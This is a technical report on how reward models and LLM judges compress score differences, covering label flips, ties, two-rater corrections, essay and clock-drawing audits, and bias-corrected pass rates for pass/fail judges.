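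The result is strong evidence against a single score per model, but weaker evidence for the role of attention. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from many users and prompts can also create loops. Random flips at a constant rate would create them too, as in the example with rewards of 0, 3 and 6. The violations were also small. The best single score lost about 0.003 bits of information per comparison, and with ties counted as half a win each, the excess was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06).

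The second test used existing data from a perception experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known and Xing could measure each person's sensitivity, *a*, directly. It ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of 1, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. A reward model trained on the most sensitive participant's choices would learn gaps six times as large as one trained on the least sensitive participant's. Fitting a separate multiplier for each rater can correct for these differences.

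Response times contained some of the information missing from the choices. A single choice gave 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while the response time gave 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. For this reason, Xing suggests that annotation platforms release their timing data. Timing data may help less with the errors that matter most, because a rater who overlooks a false claim in a fluent answer has no reason to slow down, whereas people judging tilted bars could tell when a choice was hard.

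### Estimating the flip rate

Flips are easier to detect than a uniform change of temperature because they set a minimum rate of disagreement. Bradley–Terry predicts that votes for the worse response will almost disappear as the better response becomes more obvious, but with random flips their share never falls below the flip rate, e. A developer can therefore fit e along with the rewards if the dataset has enough clear pairs.

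*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) does this for a reward model that guides the design of new crystals. Materials scientists compared diagrams of the electron energies in two crystals and chose the one with the flatter band, a feature linked to unusual magnetism and superconductivity. The team inserted the formula for p' into the training loss and used a version of the loss that gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns very low probability.

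They then froze the rewards and estimated the flip rate on held-out comparisons. The network fitted its training labels almost perfectly, including any wrong ones, so estimates from the training data are too low.

To check the method, the team took 2,714 comparisons with labels from a computed flatness score and reversed a known share at random.

| Labels reversed | Estimated flip rate |
| --- | --- |
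| 0% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 27.8% |

The 95% intervals contained the true rate in all three cases with reversed labels, but the overestimate at 20% would still badly distort a correction. A developer who assumed that 27.8% of labels were flipped when the true rate was 20% would estimate a true gap of 1 as 1.46. At a true gap of 3, the better response wins 77% of the votes. A 27.8% flip rate allows at most 72%, so the correction would have no finite answer.

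For the 3,504 expert labels, Okabe and colleagues estimate a flip rate of 5.0%, with an interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. Across that interval, the ceiling on learned gaps falls from 4.8 to 2.3. The interval leaves out uncertainty about the rewards, which can inflate the estimate because a reward model that misjudges clear pairs makes correct labels look like flips. When the team replaced their reward gap with a rougher approximation from a common method for training image generators, the estimates were 18 to 21 percentage points above the true rate in all four tests, and the estimated flip rate for the expert labels rose to 20%.

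The method assumes that flips are independent of one another, equally likely in both directions and equally common on all pairs. The flip rate must also be below one half, since otherwise reversing all the rewards would fit the votes just as well. Pairs with a true 50–50 split don't help estimate the rate, because flipping their labels leaves the split unchanged. The method also needs a prior on the overall scale of the rewards, to stop the scale from growing without limit when the model separates most pairs correctly.

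The test with reversed labels met the first group of assumptions by design, and a computed score ranks even close pairs consistently. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method separates flips from ordinary choice noise in people, whose mistakes probably cluster on difficult pairs. Even a perfect estimate of the flip rate would not determine the temperature.

### Penalties on reward size and forced choices

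Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so the winning response has 100% of the vote, and the logit of that share is infinite. A flexible network can keep widening the reward gaps between responses in its training pairs, so the scale of its rewards depends partly on when training stops and on any penalty for large rewards.

In the simplest case, the developer adds (λ/2) × gap² to the average loss per vote. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(d) + λd = p, where d is the learned gap. The table compares this penalty with the other sources of compression, assuming many votes on each pair and only one source at a time. The last column refers to raters who must pick a winner when they see a tie.

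| True gap | 10% random flips | Doubled temperature | Penalty with λ = 0.1 | Forced choices on ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 3.00 | 1.62 | 5.05 |

Like flips, the penalty compresses large gaps most, because once A wins nearly every vote, widening the gap hardly improves the fit while the penalty keeps rising. Flips and the penalty together compress gaps more than either does alone, and true gaps of 1, 3 and 6 become 0.54, 1.11 and 1.23. A developer can undo part of the penalty's effect by rescaling the rewards to fit held-out votes, as Okabe and colleagues do before estimating the flip rate. This brings the rewards back in line with the votes, including any flips and choice noise in them.

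A penalty can also pull learned rewards toward values other than zero. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a handwritten reward function and learns a correction to it from preferences. Where the handwritten function already ranks a pair correctly, the method penalises the square of the correction. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, the method penalises changes to the preferred behaviour's reward, so training mostly lowers the reward of the other behaviour. The learned reward gaps therefore shrink toward those of the handwritten function. The penalties weaken over successive rounds, so the method can still learn the true reward even if the handwritten function was badly wrong.

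Forced choices, by contrast, shrink small gaps by the largest share and leave large ones almost intact. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that raters often see two responses as equal and pick at random when the form doesn't offer a tie. In their model, A wins outright with probability σ(gap − log θ), and a larger θ means more ties. The table uses θ = 5, at which raters call two equally good responses a tie two-thirds of the time. Adding half of the ties to A's wins and taking the logit gives the learned gap. However large the true gap is, the learned gap is smaller by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), or 0.96 for θ = 5.

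There is little evidence that accounting for ties matters in practice. Liu and colleagues simulated raters with a known reward function and found that a model that accounted for ties was, on average, only 0.02 to 0.04 closer to the true gaps. Either the simulated gaps were small, or other errors were larger than the one caused by ignoring ties. They had no human data with ties, so they asked two language models to find ties in HH-RLHF. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model marked 847 as ties and the other marked 3,553. By contrast, 31% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons that Xing used were ties.

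Letting raters declare a tie doesn't solve the problem if the developer discards the ties. In the same model with θ = 5, training on the remaining votes exaggerates the gaps, turning a true gap of 1 into 1.64 and a true gap of 3 into 4.40. To recover the true gaps, the developer has to keep the ties and include their probability in the training loss.

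## Measuring shrinkage in graded scores when the human scores are noisy

Grades have a fixed unit, unlike votes between two answers. The shrinkage factor k is the forward slope, meaning the slope of the judge's grades plotted against the true grades. Nobody has the true grades, so if an LLM judge and a person both mark essays from 0 to 10, a developer has to plot the judge's grades against the person's. Errors in the human ratings flatten this line even when the judge makes no mistakes, just as noise in a probe's inputs flattens its fit. A second human rating of each item is enough to correct for this if the two raters' errors are independent.

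### The two-rater procedure

1. Choose items from the whole scale, with plenty near both ends. Without extreme items the slope is hard to estimate, and a bend in the line is easy to miss.
2. Have two people rate every item separately, without seeing each other's ratings or the judge's.
3. Run the judge on the same items with the same rubric, and average several runs if its scores vary.
4. Subtract the average human rating from the average judge score. This is the judge's severity on these items.
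5. Regress the judge's scores on the first human rating.
6. Regress the second human rating on the first.
7. Divide the judge's slope by the second human's slope.

To see why the division works, write the two ratings as H₁ = T + E₁ and H₂ = T + E₂, and the judge's score as P = a + kT + e. The constant a moves every score by the same amount, so it drops out of any slope. If the errors average zero and have no relation to T or to each other, then

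slope of P on H₁ = k · Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E₁)),

slope of H₂ on H₁ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E₁)).

Suppose that the true variance and the rating-error variance are both 1. A judge with k = 0.6 then has a slope of 0.3, which exaggerates the shrinkage, because even a perfect judge or a second human would have a slope of only 0.5. Dividing 0.3 by 0.5 recovers k = 0.6. Both slopes have the variance of H₁ in the denominator, so their ratio is the judge–human covariance divided by the human–human covariance. Economists call this method instrumental variables.

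The ratio is less precise than either slope. In this example, if the judge makes the best use of its signal, the ratio's standard error is about 0.11 with 100 items and half that with 400.

The developer can safely pick extreme items by the first rating as long as that rating is also the input to both regressions, because the selection then changes both slopes by the same factor. If the developer instead picks them by the average of the two ratings, essays that both raters happened to overrate will be too common at the top. The errors are then no longer independent, and the estimate of k comes out too low.

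Raters can share errors for other reasons, such as both giving extra credit for length. If this accounts for half of each rater's error variance, the human–human covariance rises from 1 to 1.5, and a judge with k = 0.6 that ignores length appears to have k = 0.4. A judge that rewards length even more than the raters do can look less shrunken than it is. The procedure therefore measures the judge's slope on whatever the two raters agree about, which may not be quality.

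The raters may also avoid the ends of the scale. If their ratings keep 80% of each true difference, the procedure returns 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the same judge. A ratio of 1 then means only that the judge compresses differences as much as the raters do.

Severity is also hard to measure, because the average difference between judge and human scores combines any constant strictness with the effect of shrinkage toward a point other than these items' average. Fitting a single straight line cannot separate the two. The developer can report how far below the humans the judge scores at the average item, and how that gap changes along the scale.

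### The same artefact in comparisons by quintile

Instead of running the regression, many audits sort items into fifths by human score and report how far the judge's scores are above or below the human scores in each fifth. Regression to the mean distorts these gaps, because the top fifth includes items whose human ratings happened to be too high.

In the example with both variances equal to 1 and scores measured from their average, the items in the top fifth have an average first rating of 1.98 but an average true value of only 0.99.

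| Scorer | Average score in the top fifth | Distance from the first rating | Distance from the second rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect judge | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Judge with k = 0.6 | 0.59 | −1.39 | −0.40 |

The bottom fifth shows the same error in the opposite direction. An auditor with one rating per item would report that a perfect judge overrates weak work and underrates strong work, each by about one unit. To correct this, the auditor can sort items by a first rating and measure the judge's distance from a second, whose errors did not affect the sorting.

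### Two audits of essay grading

The largest of these audits is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026). Twelve judges each graded 977 Portuguese essays three times. The essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and were graded on its scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges were six Claude models (from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6), three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and Qwen3-32B. Sunkavalli preregistered the main hypotheses, but the analysis by quality level was exploratory.

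On average, the judges scored 62 points above the human score in the weakest fifth and 216 points below it in the strongest. Some of this is due to overall severity, as the twelve judges' offsets ranged from +30 to −189 and averaged −88. With that average subtracted, the judges were 150 points too high in the weakest fifth and 128 too low in the strongest, which is much more symmetrical than the raw figures.

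The rest could be shrinkage, rating error or both. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so if they were roughly normal, the quintile figures imply a slope of about 0.45 on the human score. A perfect judge would show the same slope if the reliability of the human scores (the share of their variance that isn't error) were 0.45. If the reliability were 0.7, k would be about 0.64. The ENEM data are not enough to tell these cases apart, because they contain only one set of scores per essay and no information about who gave them. Sunkavalli therefore calls the quintile figures upper bounds.

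For a better test, the audit used four sets of English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters graded each essay independently. Eleven judges graded 350 essays from each set. Claude Sonnet 4 was not among them because its provider had withdrawn it by then. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rating and compared the judges' scores with the second.

| ASAP essay set | Width of the scale | Median change in the judges' distance from humans as quality rises |
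| --- | --- | --- |
| Set 1 | 5 points | −0.72, and negative for all 11 judges |
| Set 2 | not given | none |
| Set 7 | 12 points | −3.28, and negative for all 11 judges |
| Set 8, long narratives | 25 points | +2.04 |

Compression was present in two sets, absent from one and reversed in one. These figures are in score points, not fractions of a true difference, so they show the direction of the effect but not k. The reversal could mean that the judges exaggerated differences between the narratives, or that the human raters understated them. In the two sets that showed compression, the judges were limited to 100 tokens per reply, which left no room to reason before grading. A judge that reasons first might extract more information from the essay and shrink its scores less.

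*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes the human-on-human slope, which can't be computed from the ENEM data. Its essays come from ELLIPSE, a corpus of writing by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had graded each essay on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary, using five levels. The study used 258 essays, so each judge gave 1,548 grades. The judges included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all run in September 2026. The study also tested two ways of asking for a grade from Jev, a model that returns probabilities over permitted answers and writes no text.

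The judges' slopes on the human label ranged from 0.29 for one version of Jev to 0.44 for Gemini. One human rater's slope on the other was 0.50. The label is the average of two ratings, so it contains less error than a single rating. If one rating predicts another with a slope of 0.50, a perfect judge would have a slope of 0.67 on the average of two. Comparing the judges with 0.50 therefore understates their compression, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out.

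Rounding has the opposite effect. The study rounded each average to a whole level, and 47% of the averages were halfway between levels and were rounded up. By a rough calculation from how often the raters disagreed, this extra error lowers a perfect judge's slope to about 0.58. With that correction, the judges' shrinkage factors are between 0.5 and 0.76. This is real compression if the raters' errors were independent, but much less than the raw slopes suggest.

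The judges' severity was the bigger problem. Of the human labels, 36% were at level 4 or 5, but none of these five judges gave those levels more than about 4% of the time. Jev's first version graded 1.25 levels below the label on average. Moving all of its grades up one level raised its exact agreement with the labels from 13% to 50%, about the rate for a human rater. This shift didn't change the slope, except through cut-offs at the top of the scale.

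This makes it hard to say what the judges shrink toward. With k around 0.64 and an offset of about one level from the unrounded human average, Jev's line would match the human scores nearly three levels below the average essay, which is below the bottom of the scale. Jev graded above the label only 0.5% of the time. It scored the weakest essays too low, but by less than the strongest ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters had learned to grade against other learners of the same age, a convention that wasn't in the judges' rubric. If so, the raters and the judges were measuring different things, which is not shrinkage from a noisy signal. But the rubric cannot have forced harsh grading, because Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, received the same text and was only 0.23 levels below the unrounded human average.

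### Clock drawings, and answers with a known key

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, May 2026) reports a pattern that looks closer to a pull toward the middle. Doctors screen for cognitive impairment by asking patients to draw a clock, and score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable) to 5 (accurate). The team gave 597 drawings, about 100 at each human score, to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5 had the smallest errors of the four, but it still gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings labelled 0. Of the 100 labelled 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5.

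Adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each level, raised GPT-5's accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings labelled 5, but only from 35% to 41% on drawings labelled 0. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that medical wording made the model cautious, but when they removed it from the prompt, accuracy on drawings labelled 5 fell to 5%. They conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to the models. Two prompt variations are weak evidence for that, especially since one of them more than doubled accuracy on drawings labelled 5.

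Each drawing had only one human score, so rating error is again mixed in with shrinkage. This error may matter most at the bottom of the scale. The drawings came from a test set of roughly 12,700, of which only 97 were labelled 0. Even if raters rarely gave a 0 to a drawing that belonged one level up, such mistakes could account for a fair share of those 97.

An image model that the team trained on human scores serves as a partial control. Noise in the human scores flattens both models' lines, so it cannot explain a difference between them. GPT-5's slope was lower by 0.05, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.096. Errors toward the centre made up 34% of GPT-5's scores and 26% of the image model's. This is decent evidence of a small amount of extra compression in GPT-5.

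Auditors can avoid rating error altogether by using answers whose correctness they know from a benchmark. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) did this by having judges rate correct and incorrect answers from 1 to 5, both with and without access to the right answer.

| Information given to the judges | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the right answer | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
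| With the right answer | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

Giving the judges the right answer doubled the gap, as the noise account of shrinkage predicts. If we take the informed ratings as true values, the uninformed ratings had k = 0.48 and shrank toward 2.99, almost exactly the middle of the scale. The conditions differ in more than noise, because a judge with the right answer can compare against it, while one without it has to solve the problem or go by appearance. Two group averages also can't show whether the relationship between the two sets of ratings is linear. But this is the only audit in this report that changes the judge's information while keeping the items the same, so it is the best evidence here that missing information causes the compression.

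### Scores that gather near one end

In theory, scores need not shrink toward the midpoint of the scale. If a judge behaves as if most answers deserve an 8 out of 10 and has k = 0.4, an answer worth 9 scores 8 + 0.4 × (9 − 8) = 8.4 on average, a loss of 0.6 points, while an answer worth 3 scores 8 + 0.4 × (3 − 8) = 6, a gain of 3 points.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that some judges' scores crowd near the top of the scale. They had 12 judge models separately rate a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred responses often averaged above 8, but some of the strongest judges gave rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

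Crowded scores produce ties. On a scale from 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave both responses in a pair the same score about 42% of the time, and InternLM2.5 did so 69% of the time. With ten levels, the Llama model's ties fell to 27%, so the coarse scale caused some of them. These tie rates don't measure k, because the responses had no true grades and may simply have been good. The judges missed differences that the preference labels recorded, but small true differences would also produce ties on a coarse scale.

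*RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six video reward models with human ratings. VideoReward and an early version of VideoScore gave mostly low scores, while VisionReward and a later version of VideoScore scored many videos near the top of the scale. The models have different output ranges, so the team first converted their scores to a scale from 1 to 5, and where each cluster falls depends partly on that conversion. For reward models that learn from comparisons, the zero point is arbitrary even before conversion.

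The spread of a judge's scores is also a poor guide to shrinkage. The slope of the judge's scores on the human scores equals their correlation times the judge's standard deviation, divided by the humans'. When Tang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a rubric, its standard deviation fell from 1.50 to 1.16, but its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.59. The slope fell by only about 7%, because most of the lost spread was noise.

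### The mean or the mode of the judge's distribution

Before an LLM judge writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each possible grade. A developer can have the judge write the most likely grade, which is the mode, or can average the grades weighted by their probabilities, which gives the mean. If the probabilities are accurate, the mean minimises squared error and the mode is right most often.

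The mean and the mode of a judge's posterior shrink differently. Suppose 80% of answers deserve a 4, and 10% each deserve a 3 and a 5. A judge picks up a signal that is four times as likely from a 5 as from either other grade. By Bayes' rule, the mean is then 4.2 and the mode is still 4. If the signal is sixteen times as likely from a 5, the mean is 4.6 and the mode is 5. The mode doesn't move at all on weak evidence but moves the full point on strong evidence. The mean moves partway in both cases and reaches 5 only when the judge is certain.

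Sampling a grade at random from the distribution gives the same average as using the mean, and so the same forward slope, but it adds scatter, which can be large. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, individual ratings matched a judge's own most frequent rating 70% to 80% of the time for the steadiest models and 40% to 50% for others. Replacing sampled ratings with the mean raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points.

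Tang and colleagues compared the mean with scores that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote by choosing the most likely token at each step. The written scores differed in only 58 of 240 pairs of videos, while the means differed in 239. If each tie counts as half right, accuracy rises from about 60% with written scores to 79% with means. The standard deviation rose only from 0.20 to 0.26, so the mean ordered the videos more accurately but restored little of the scale. Because the written scores could include decimals, they only approximate the mode.

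Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two rules on the same probabilities, for a set of chatbot replies with three grades. With one set of probabilities from Jev, exact agreement was 56.2% for the mode and 55.4% for the rounded mean. With another set, it was 64.6% and 66.7%. How the developer asked the question affected agreement far more than which rule they used. Rounding the mean also discards the small differences that make it useful for ranking.

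### Scale limits that look like shrinkage

A bounded scale can make scores look shrunken even when the judge's underlying impressions are not. Suppose a judge's raw impression equals the true grade plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge reports any impression outside the range from 1 to 5 as the nearest endpoint. Its average scores will then shrink toward the middle of the scale.

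| True grade | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 3.92 |
| 5 | 4.60 |

A straight line fitted to equal numbers of items at each grade has a slope of 0.82. The shape of the loss helps distinguish it from Gaussian shrinkage, because the loss is concentrated at the ends of the scale, while Gaussian shrinkage pulls every score toward the mean by the same proportion. Human ratings have the same limits. The two-rater ratio is 1 if the raters are as noisy as this judge and below 1 if they are more accurate.

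This matters for the clock scores, because any error on a drawing labelled 0 has to be upward and any error on one labelled 5 has to be downward. Comparing neighbouring levels is more informative. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings labelled 4 and to 22 of those labelled 5. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that the model could give top scores but avoided doing so. A simpler explanation is that it could barely tell the two levels apart, since avoiding top scores would, on its own, lower both counts but leave a difference between them. At the bottom of the scale, GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings labelled 0 and to only 2 of those labelled 1. It did separate these two levels, so a strict threshold for giving a 0 is a more plausible explanation there.

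The limits of the scale also affect audits that change the prompt and measure how the score moves, because a judge that already gives 5 can only move down. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), an audit of how prior scores affect a judge's ratings, checked for this after finding mostly downward shifts. The shifts were somewhat larger near the top of the scale, as expected if the ceiling played a part. But the ceiling could not explain all of them, because 50 of 60 effects away from it were still negative, with an average of −0.23 points. Audits of shrinkage could do a similar check by refitting the slope without the items near either end of the scale.

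### Reliability coefficients and the choice of items

A judge's reliability coefficient is the true variance divided by the total variance, so it depends on how much the items differ. A judge whose errors have variance 1 has a reliability of 0.5 on items with true variance 1, and 0.8 on items with true variance 4. Reliability also doesn't detect shrinkage, because halving every score's distance from the average halves the slope but leaves the coefficient unchanged. Some evaluators nevertheless report the coefficient and treat a high value as a sign of quality.

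*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which a reliability coefficient describes the answers being graded rather than the judge's reliability. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points, and Zhu had built the answers so that the correct verdicts were known. For the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20, a standard coefficient for yes/no items, was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts, which contain no errors.

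In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% got nearly the same KR-20, 0.451 and 0.457, when the second checked more varied answers. Errors that cluster within answers also raise KR-20 because they look like consistency. Haiku's errors clustered this way, and if they had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. Zhu recommends reporting the KR-20 of the correct verdicts beside the judge's own whenever the correct verdicts are available.

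Agreement between repeated runs has a different weakness, which is that a judge can be consistent with itself without agreeing closely with human raters. In Sunkavalli's audit, every judge needed only one or two runs per essay to reach a self-consistency of 0.80, but in three of the four ASAP sets even the best judge was further from a human rating than a second trained rater was. Between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs came from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness in the output. Lowering it makes a judge's scores more consistent but doesn't make its slope any steeper.

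The two-rater procedure also depends on a reliability, because the second human's slope on the first is itself a reliability. That slope has to be measured on the same items as the judge's slope. Suppose a developer measures a judge's slope as 0.3 on items where human reliability is 0.5, but divides it by a reliability of 0.8 from a published study of more varied work. The estimate of k is then 0.375 instead of 0.6, and a correction based on it would stretch the scores far too much.

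## Pass/fail judges and verifiers with known error rates

Because a pass/fail judge cannot give an answer an intermediate score, its shrinkage appears in the pass rates of different models, which are closer together than their true rates. How much closer depends on how often the judge passes incorrect answers and how often it fails correct ones.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes. Its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails, so 1 − specificity is its false-positive rate. If a fraction θ of the answers are correct, then

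observed pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) = J × θ + (1 − specificity),

where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. If we code a pass and a correct answer as 1, J is the slope of the verdicts on the truth, so it plays the part that k plays for graded scores.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, which gives J = 0.6.

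| True pass rate | Observed pass rate | Share of passed answers that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.42 | 43% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 96% |

A ten-point difference in true pass rate between two models is measured as six points. The observed rate is too high for models whose true rate is below 0.75 and too low for those above it.

### The crossing point

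The judge's pass rate equals the true pass rate when wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. This happens when the true pass rate is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, which here is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. For a judge with sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9, J is the same but the two pass rates are equal at 0.25.

The crossing point need not equal the share of correct answers in the judge's training data. Suppose that 70% of the training answers were correct and that the judge computes a calibrated probability that each answer is correct. If it passes each answer at random with that probability, its line crosses at 0.70. Suppose instead that it passes every answer that is more likely correct than not, and that its signals are normally distributed, with means for correct and incorrect answers one standard deviation apart. It then passes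 91% of the correct answers and 64% of the incorrect ones, and its line crosses at 0.88.

The crossing point can fall almost anywhere, depending on the measured error rates. The table uses figures from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J | Crossing point |
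| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based answer checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 0 |
| LLM verifier on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on answers with artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The rule-based checker understates every model's pass rate, because it rejects some correct answers and never accepts a wrong one.

### Correcting a pass rate

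Solving the line for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / J.

An observed rate of 0.42 becomes (0.42 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.2. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. To measure the judge's error rates, the developer needs people to label a calibration sample that includes both correct and incorrect answers.

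Lee and colleagues build their confidence interval from three sources of sampling error. These are the observed pass rate p on n test answers, the specificity measured on m₀ incorrect answers and the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct ones:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of its centre. Before computing it, the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the test count, so that a small sample without errors doesn't make the judge look perfect. It also moves the centre slightly and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every true rate. An interval around the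 raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the crossing point.

The variance grows as J falls because the correction magnifies sampling errors along with the signal. Suppose half the answers are correct, the test set is very large, and the calibration sample has 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 (J = 0.6) gives an interval of about ±9 points. With both at 0.65 (J = 0.3), the interval is ±22 points, and narrowing it to ±9 would take nearly six times as many calibration labels.

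Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 when their example judge passes 30% of the answers. But their formula gives a width of about 0.13, even though this case is favourable because the corrected estimate is 0 and cutting the interval off there removes half of it. At a true rate of 0.5, a width of 0.1 takes about 640 labels. Their procedure narrows the interval by dividing the labels unevenly. It labels a pilot sample of, for example, ten answers of each kind, then gives more of the remaining labels to the kind that contributes more to the uncertainty.

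With 200 labels, a developer could also estimate the rate without the judge, by counting how many of 200 randomly chosen answers are correct. At a true rate of 0.5, this gives ±7 points, better than the ±9 from the example judge. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that the correction can beat plain counting only if J is above about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

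### Using the labels twice

The corrected estimate uses the human labels only to measure the judge. If the labelled answers are a random sample from the model under test, they also show directly how often that model is right. PPI++, a method that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares with the correction, uses both kinds of information:

estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test set − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample).

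For a large test set, the best λ is θ(1 − θ)J/[p(1 − p)], which is the slope of truth on verdict (the reverse slope). In the example with θ = 0.5, λ is 0.625, and the interval with 200 human labels is about ±5.5 points. PPI++ therefore multiplies by the reverse slope, whereas the correction divides by the forward slope. As J approaches 0, λ does too, and the estimate then relies only on the human labels.

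The advantage disappears if the labelled answers come from a different population. Suppose the developer labels answers from a model that is right half the time, then tests a model that is right 20% of the time. PPI++ with the same λ gives 0.5 + 0.625 × (0.42 − 0.60) = 0.39, while the corrected estimate is still 0.2. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations of a simpler version with λ = 1. A change in the share of correct answers does not affect their correction as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

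*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood to estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, from a small set of human labels and all the judge's verdicts. Without further restrictions, this estimator has the same variance as PPI++ in large samples. The paper then requires each error rate to lie inside a 75% credible interval computed from the labelled data, to rule out implausible values.

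On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the limits lowered mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the gain from collecting a tenth more labels. A version that sorts answers by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%. These gains come with some bias. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case of error rates fixed at slightly wrong values, where more data keeps reducing the variance but never removes the bias. Tight limits therefore help most when labels are scarce. The experiments take their labels from the model under test, so they don't address whether labels from one model can be used for another.

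### Calibration shared between models

Reusing one set of error rates is attractive because each new model then needs no human labels. When two models share a calibration, the false-positive rate cancels out of the comparison, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. The shared correction can therefore widen the gap but never change which model is ahead. If the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, the corrected scores do too, by a larger margin.

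The raw comparison can easily rank two models wrongly if one model's answers are harder for the judge to assess. Suppose both models are right 70% of the time. The judge has its usual error rates on model B, but its sensitivity on model A is 0.8 instead of 0.9. The raw pass rates are 0.72 for B and 0.65 for A. Correcting both with B's error rates gives 0.70 for B and 0.58 for A, which widens the false gap from 7 points to 12.

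Fiedler studied this in simulations with a true gap of 5 points. With one model's J fixed at 0.3, the error of the shared correction grew steadily as the other model's J rose. By the time the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw gap, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed most of the bias but gave wide intervals at low J. PPI++, which used labels from each model, stayed accurate.

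Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right choice, which could be checked against the benchmark's answer key. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge. The shared correction uses error rates measured on Qwen's answers.

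| Subject | J on Gemma / on Qwen | True lead | Raw | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
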